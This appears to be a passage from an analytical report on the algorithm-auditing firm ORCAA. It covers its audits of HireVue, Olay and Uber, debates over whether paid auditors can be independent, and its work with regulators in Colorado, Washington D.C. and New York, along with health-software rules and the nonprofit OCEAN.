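The same press release announced that HireVue had dropped visual analysis, which had used the movement of candidates' faces to help score them. HireVue said it had made the decision independently, in early 2020, because better language processing had left visual analysis with little to add. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, said in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that negative news coverage had also played a part. ORCAA's report confirms that the change began before the audit, although readers of the press release could easily have credited the audit with it. The report also shows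 that the change was incomplete, since HireVue was removing visual features from older models only as each came up for its annual review.

### Olay's Skin Advisor

Olay's Skin Advisor recommends skincare products from a selfie. In 2021 Olay hired ORCAA to assess it for bias, with help from Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI. Olay disclosed in *03 Steps to #DecodeTheBias* that the tool was less accurate for the youngest and oldest users and slightly less accurate for people with darker skin. It worked best for people in their thirties. Olay said it had begun adding a wider range of ages and skin tones to its data, and it linked to the full report.

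The company published these findings as part of an advertising campaign. According to AdExchanger's *Olay Launches Campaign To Elevate Diverse Female Coders And Fight Algorithmic Bias*, the campaign included national television spots and print advertisements featuring Buolamwini and aimed to send at least 1,000 young women of colour to coding camps. Olay vice president Stephanie Headley said the company was excited because "we didn't know this was happening" before the assessment.

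Olay's case is good evidence that a paying client will sometimes publish an unfavourable audit. But the result suited Olay unusually well, because its campaign's message was that bias hides in algorithms, and admitting to some made the company look honest. The legal risk was also low, since a poor face cream recommendation is unlikely to lead to a discrimination suit. An employer who admitted that its hiring software worked less well for Black applicants could expect one.

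Olay's announcement gave no new accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much the extra data helped. The trade publication Happi reports that the tool now uses technology from the company Haut.AI to check selfies, so the 2021 findings may no longer apply.

### Uber's governance

ORCAA reviewed Uber's systems and processes for managing AI. On 4 December 2024, in *Uber publishes ORCAA's report on its AI governance*, Appel (2024) congratulated Uber on its "impressive work in this area". In the one sentence of the verdict that Uber quotes on its website, ORCAA credits the governance structure with a broad definition of AI risk, covering people inside and outside the company, and "a clear process" for keeping someone accountable for that risk.

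A council of senior staff from different departments oversees Uber's AI policy, and an office co-chaired by the legal team carries out the council's objectives. One working group chooses products to test for fairness, and a team of data scientists looks for unintended differences in how products affect different groups of people. The quoted sentence omits how many products these teams had tested, what they found and whether Uber had ever changed or withdrawn a product as a result.

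ORCAA reviewed Uber's governance of algorithms and did not assess whom a particular system harms, so the review was not an algorithmic audit in the usual sense. ORCAA does not call it one, and sells governance advice as a separate service. Such a review can be useful, because a company is unlikely to catch an algorithm's errors if nobody is responsible for checking it. However, readers who see ORCAA's name on Uber's website may assume that ORCAA tested the algorithms that set fares and drivers' pay.

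Researchers at Oxford studied those outcomes without Uber's involvement. They analysed records that 258 drivers had obtained under data protection law and volunteered for the study, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The OECD's summary, *Uber's AI Pricing Algorithm Increases Fares and Cuts Driver Pay, Studies Find* (2025), reports that under dynamic pricing, drivers earned less, riders paid more and Uber took a larger share. This does not contradict ORCAA, because a company can have a clear process for managing risk and still choose prices that are bad for its drivers.

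### The independence objection

Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, used the HireVue audit to argue that paid auditors have too little reason to be critical. He made the case in a 2021 Fast Company article, *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, and at greater length in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*.

Engler starts from the fact that the client chooses the auditor. Auditors may care about their reputations, but he expects their survival to depend on selling their services. There is no public evidence that ORCAA has softened a finding to keep a client, but this only partly answers Engler, who worries that harsh auditors across the market will lose work to lenient ones. Clients can switch auditors, and HireVue used DCI Consulting Group when New York City began to require bias audits of hiring tools, though this does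 not mean that it was unhappy with ORCAA. HireVue and ORCAA had planned to keep working together after the 2020 audit, which raises another difficulty, since Engler thinks an auditor should have no other financial relationship with its client.

A client can also limit what the auditor examines. Engler wrote that ORCAA's report made clear the firm had proposed "more holistic examinations" of HireVue's algorithms, but the report contains no such proposal. Zuloaga told The Markup nearly the opposite. She said that HireVue was open to any type of audit and did not limit the auditors' access, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one use case to keep the discussions concrete. O'Neil said she could not comment, so confidentiality left HireVue as the only party able to describe how the two sides had agreed the scope.

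If Zuloaga is right, ORCAA could have tested the models but chose to rely on documents and interviews instead. That would mean HireVue didn't restrict the audit. Voluntary audits are usually defended on the grounds that they give auditors access that outsiders lack. Deborah Raji, one of ORCAA's affiliates, argues in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* that companies block independent auditors and sometimes take legal action against them. But this defence is weaker if ORCAA had access to the models and didn't test them.

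Engler contrasts ORCAA's work with an audit of another hiring company, Pymetrics, by researchers at Northeastern University. They examined source code and data for seven models, some picked at random, and created artificial data to stress-test the code. They did not tell Pymetrics in advance what they would do. Pymetrics paid them too, but through a grant paid before it saw the results, and they kept the right to publish. However, they did not disclose the bias statistics for the finished models. The comparison shows that a paid auditor can negotiate better terms, though two audits are too few to show that academics are more rigorous than consultants.

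The strongest evidence against HireVue concerns publicity. Engler had to agree not to share the report in order to download it, so he could accuse the company of misrepresenting the audit but could not quote the passages that supported him. Parker disputed the accusation. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, praised ORCAA's analysis as "very thoughtful" but said that turning it into marketing undermined the whole field. An auditor can refuse some of these terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, said she had turned down audits when clients insisted on reviewing them before publication.

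In its report, ORCAA praised its client, writing that HireVue's decision to seek an audit and act on the findings was evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness and bias". ORCAA had weak grounds for saying this because it had not checked whether HireVue carried out the steps it promised.

Finally, no standard defines what counts as passing an algorithmic audit. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) reported that HireVue had "passed", a word ORCAA did not use for its verdict. The four-fifths rule tests for one kind of bias, but no agreed test covers whether an assessment is clear enough to candidates or works well enough for people with disabilities. Financial auditors follow common standards and can be liable if they help conceal fraud. Engler found no equivalent for algorithms, and thought that under clear standards the HireVue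 audit might count only as a case study or review.

Appel accepted much of this. He told VentureBeat that an algorithmic audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered, and suggested that the law should require companies to disclose audit reports as they do financial statements. In his view, the complaints about HireVue showed what happens without legal requirements. The lack of such requirements fairly explains ORCAA's weak bargaining position, but the firm did not need a new law to ask for a contract that let it correct a client's description of its work.

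### Private fixes and public trust

A confidential audit can still do some good. HireVue changed how it handled short answers and made its models less sensitive to arbitrary word choices, such as "soda" or "pop". Wired reported that Siemens had hired O'Neil to help it build an internal auditing system, which could improve many algorithms without producing anything public. Engler acknowledged that HireVue's audit might have led to improvements and gave the public slightly more information than a purely internal review. He pointed out that Amazon had found its résumé-screening tool biased against women and eventually scrapped it, and that the public learned of this only when a Reuters reporter investigated.

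The Amazon case also shows why companies prefer secrecy. People remember that the company built a sexist algorithm and may forget that it discovered the problem itself. If ORCAA insisted on publishing every result, more lawyers would probably advise their companies against an audit, and some fixable problems would go unnoticed. But when an audit is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the client acted on it or ignored it. Confidentiality is therefore reasonable when the client wants private advice, but much harder to justify when it wants to advertise the result.

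O'Neil has continued to warn about the limits of audits, and on Scaling Laws' *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill* (2026) she discussed where they might create a false sense of security. She also turns down some work. She told the Super Data Science Podcast in July 2026 that TikTok representatives had asked her three times to help defend the company in a lawsuit over harm to young women, and that she refused because she thought TikTok was harming young women.

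By then few private clients were seeking ORCAA's services. O'Neil said they had "disappeared" after Donald Trump's re-election, because they had usually come to her out of fear of regulators or lawsuits.

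## Work for governments and claimants, and the demand created by law

After its private clients left, ORCAA still had customers who wanted it to examine other organizations' systems. O'Neil told the Super Data Science Podcast that the firm was working with "lots and lots of law firms", including on class actions, and with many state attorneys general.

These clients can legally compel access that a voluntary auditor would have to negotiate. An attorney general can demand a company's records, and a company facing a lawsuit has to hand over relevant data. The company cannot steer ORCAA towards an easy use case or quote only the flattering parts of its findings in a press release. But the paying client still has an interest in the result, because a state that has sued a lender wants evidence against it. The lender's experts can challenge that evidence in court, a check that voluntary audits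 lack.

Few of these cases are public. The one O'Neil describes in detail is the Illinois payday loan case, which predates ORCAA. At a 2026 meeting of insurance actuaries, she gave a student lending example from the firm's work without naming the client. *Navigating Risk and Fairness in P&C Insurance with Algorithmic Auditing* (Nibbelin, 2026) reports that the example involved a racial gap in interest rates and a dispute over whether a student's major was a legitimate reason to charge more. Colleges may steer students towards certain majors to improve graduation rates, so charging more based on major could penalise students for a choice that was only partly theirs.

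A regulator can apply one test to every company in a sector. In the version of Explainable Fairness that O'Neil showed the actuaries, companies propose explanations for a gap and the regulator accepts or rejects them.

### Colorado's missing test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) bars insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, sex and other characteristics, including through their use of models and outside data, such as credit scores or shopping habits. The insurance commissioner had to write the detailed rules, and ORCAA joined that effort in April 2022, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Division of Insurance Partners with ORCAA to Protect Colorado Insurance Consumers* (2022). In the announcement, which State of Reform reprinted, O'Neil said that clear standards for each industry would protect consumers and tell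 companies what the state expected of them. ORCAA also explained to insurers how they could infer applicants' race from names and addresses, according to Carlton Fields' *The Picture Becomes Clearer as Colorado Holds Second Stakeholder Meeting*.

The Division dealt with governance first. Life insurers have had to follow its rules on managing outside data and models since November 2023. InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the Division extended these rules to car and health insurers in October 2025.

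The statistical test has taken longer. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, from 2023, would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race, test approvals and premiums for unfair differences, and then test individual variables. The Division has not adopted a testing rule, so it has excused insurers from describing their tests in their annual reports. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) limited this waiver to reports due by December 2025. The Division reissued the bulletin in June 2026 and extended the waiver until it adopts a testing standard, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

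O'Neil founded ORCAA partly to show regulators how to measure discrimination. Five years after Colorado passed its law, insurers there must document how they oversee their models but still have no official bias test to run. It is not public how much of the draft ORCAA wrote or why the draft stalled.

### Car insurance in Washington, D.C.

Washington, D.C., asked ORCAA to measure a possible racial gap in insurance prices. The District's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) had already examined some insurers' pricing models and found no factor that directly introduced bias, but it could not tell whether ordinary factors together still produced a gap.

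It therefore required every company selling private car insurance in the District to supply data. Under DISB's *Initiative to Evaluate Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, ORCAA would infer applicants' race and apply the same tests to every insurer. The department would look at the prices the models produced, without asking for their formulas, and would not publish any single company's data.

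The final report, DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance*, came out in November 2024 and covers 2019 to 2021. It defines premiums as racially equitable if the groups' averages are close enough after accounting for "allowed factors". DISB allowed factors that had an understandable connection with insurance losses, such as driving record, and factors it did not expect to correlate strongly with race, such as gender. ORCAA focused on policies covering one car and one driver, which made up 64% of the total.

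| Inferred race of driver | Average annual premium |
|---|---|
| White | $705 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $722 |
| Hispanic | $849 |
| Black | $1,031 |

The gap between Black and white drivers was $326. Accounting for driving record and three other factors reduced it to $295, and adding the remaining allowed factors, including marital status and coverage limits, reduced it to $271. Together, the allowed factors explained about a sixth of the gap.

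Insurers set premiums by formula and do not use race, so the rest of the gap had to come from other parts of their formulas. DISB suspected credit-based insurance scores and discounts for homeowners, but had not collected data on either. It also lacked data on the value of the cars, the factor that had worried Appel when ORCAA was designing its balancing test. DISB left that test for later and set no threshold for an acceptable gap, so the study could measure the disparity but could not establish that anyone had broken a rule.

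ORCAA could match premiums with claims for 237,595 policies. On average, Black drivers on these policies paid 1.44 times as much as white drivers but had 2.38 times the losses. For every dollar of premium, losses came to 60 cents for Black drivers and 36 cents for white drivers. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that insurers were overcharging Black drivers relative to their risk. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the industry quickly claimed vindication, and NAMIC, a trade association for mutual insurers, said the study did not support a finding of unfair discrimination "even with flawed methodology".

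DISB did not think past claims explained much of the gap. From limited data, it estimated that each claim added about $30 to the next premium. Even if Black drivers had averaged one more claim each, that would explain only $30 of the remaining $271, and more than 80% of drivers in every group had no claims. However, DISB could not see claims made with previous insurers.

The department also saw reasons for higher losses that were unrelated to bad driving. Wealthier people are more likely to park off the street and can pay for some repairs without claiming, and their neighbourhoods may have better roads. If such conditions cause the extra claims, a premium that matches a group's expected cost can still charge people for conditions such as bad roads.

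DISB's *Unintentional Bias Claims Analysis* sets out the next study, which would collect claims for 2022 to 2024 from the ten largest insurers and compare them with street lighting, road conditions and other local data. The plan does not mention ORCAA. It also wrongly describes the 2.38 figure as the ratio after controlling for driver and vehicle characteristics, when ORCAA had compared simple averages. Insurers were still commenting on the draft plan in April 2026.

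### Advising regulators and selling to insurers

In June 2023, while the D.C. study was still under way, ORCAA announced INFER, a bias-testing service for insurers that it offered with the company Octagram. The two firms had appeared together at an actuaries' conference the month before (Appel, 2023, *ORCAA and Octagram at CAS Spring Meeting*).

This was at least a potential conflict of interest. A firm that sells bias tests gains when a regulator makes insurers run them, especially if the required test resembles its own. It might also hesitate to embarrass insurers that could become customers.

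Some features of the public work reduced the danger. Colorado's announcement listed Airbnb among ORCAA's clients, so the state knew its adviser also worked for companies. DISB invited comments from insurers and consumer groups and chose the allowed factors itself. The method ORCAA used to infer race is public, so a rule based on it would not force insurers to buy from ORCAA.

But ORCAA does not explain on its website how it handles such conflicts, or whether it would accept work from an insurer whose data it had examined for a regulator. When the podcast host asked O'Neil "who audits the auditors?", she said that auditors should publish their methods and code. That would help outsiders spot a weak test, but it would not show who else was paying the auditor. INFER may have come to little in any case, since ORCAA no longer lists it among its services. An insurer could still buy similar testing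 through Pilot.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 seemed to be the legal mandate for audits that ORCAA had been waiting for. Employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. ORCAA offers the audit to employers and software vendors, and provides a sample report on a fictional company, NewCo, and its hiring program, ToolX.

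The audit must report impact ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also left auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The mandate produced few public audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that it does not cover their tools. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided they did not need to publish.

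For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people working under the law and reached a similar conclusion. They found that most companies considered their tools exempt, auditors struggled to get data, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

Enforcement did little to change employers' minds. The New York State Comptroller judged it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law remained in force and the city promised to improve enforcement, so demand for audits could still grow.

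ORCAA would have to compete for that work with DCI Consulting, which HireVue chose, and with other auditors such as Eticas. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to streamline compliance. Once a law fixes the calculation, a program can do much of the work, and a small consultancy loses some of its advantage.

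O'Neil also sees cheap audits as a threat to quality. She told people considering an auditing law in Massachusetts that some of her competitors would "write whatever you want to hear for a fee", and that she charged more because she was thorough. She has a financial interest in saying so. But an employer that buys an audit only to satisfy the law has little reason to pay extra for one that might find problems, so her warning is plausible even if it is unfair to particular rivals.

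### Health software and federal work

ORCAA built another product around HTI-1, a December 2023 federal rule on health software. Developers of certified systems must report on how they built and tested their predictive tools, such as a program that warns doctors which patients may develop sepsis. ORCAA and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation offer to help with these reports. They will design measures of fairness and accuracy, run outside studies of a tool, or review reports that a developer has already drafted. Duke has put more than 20 AI tools into clinical care, experience that ORCAA's small core staff could not easily supply.

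This market depends on reporting requirements for predictive tools, which the US health department proposed to drop in December 2025 as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. The proposal would remove developers' legal reason to buy ORCAA's compliance reports, though hospitals might still want evidence that a tool works.

ORCAA was also an inaugural member of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 organisations that the government convened in 2024 to help develop safety standards. Membership let the firm contribute to those discussions but does not show that it had a federal contract. O'Neil says some federal agencies were clients but are "no longer working on that stuff with us". She did not name them or say how much of the firm's income they provided.

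ORCAA's loss of private clients after the 2024 election suggests that companies respond more to the threat of enforcement than to the law itself. New York's audit requirement was still in force, and state attorneys general could still sue. But O'Neil's account is the only evidence of why the clients left, and some may have built their own auditing teams or hired a cheaper auditor.

She hoped that new state laws would revive demand. In the July 2026 interview she said that Illinois had passed a law requiring audits that week, that Connecticut had recently passed one too, and that both would take effect in 2027. She did not say which companies the laws covered or what the audits would test, and she was unsure whether the Illinois law went beyond AI systems. Demand for ORCAA's work depends on these details. For instance, a law about catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models would create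 little demand for bias tests of lending software, and a law limited to AI might not cover a rule-based business like the payday lender.

### OCEAN and the people who cannot pay

After TikTok's third request for help, O'Neil says, she realised that she wanted to work for the young people suing the company, and that they would never approach her because they could not afford her. She helped found the nonprofit OCEAN to offer data work to lawyers who could not afford to hire her.

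OCEAN has worked with Meetali Jain, who represents parents whose children died by suicide after talking to AI chatbots. O'Neil also gave a deposition in a lawsuit against an education company that, she says, took students' data and scored them without their parents' permission. She counts her podcast, *AI Skeptics*, as part of OCEAN's work.

Companies often respond to such lawsuits by arguing that the person would have come to harm anyway. O'Neil advises the lawyers on which data to demand so they can look for a pattern across many people. The earlier hiring example shows why this helps. The invented employer interviewed 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, and this time we assume that no legitimate factor explains the difference.

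At the men's rate, the employer would have interviewed 300 women, so the bias cost women 120 interviews. But it rejected 820 women, and would have rejected 700 of them anyway. For any one rejected woman, with nothing else known about her, the chance that bias cost her the interview is

120 ÷ 820 = 14.6%.

That falls well short of "more likely than not", the usual standard of proof in an American civil case. But the evidence for the group is strong, because the statistical test from the HireVue example gives a *z* of about 6.3, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation. A court could also estimate the value of 120 lost interviews and divide the money among all 820 women without knowing which of them had lost one.

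Chatbot cases are harder because they lack such a simple comparison. Unhappy teenagers may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a high rate of self-harm among heavy users would not prove that the chatbot caused it. Records over time could show whether users got worse after they started talking to the chatbot, or after the company changed the product. O'Neil told the podcast that the data, once she got it, would not support the claim that chatbots help children with anxiety. A defence lawyer could use that remark to challenge her as an expert.

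Individual claimants sometimes win. O'Neil pointed to a recent verdict that made social media companies pay for one girl's anxiety and depression. She thinks lawsuits can bring accountability faster than regulation, partly because lobbyists cannot influence a jury.

OCEAN depends on charities and foundations to fund its free work. O'Neil has not said who its donors are or how much it has raised. She said that after ten years of looking for paid auditing work, she found it easy to offer lawyers free help but hard to get foundations to fund it.
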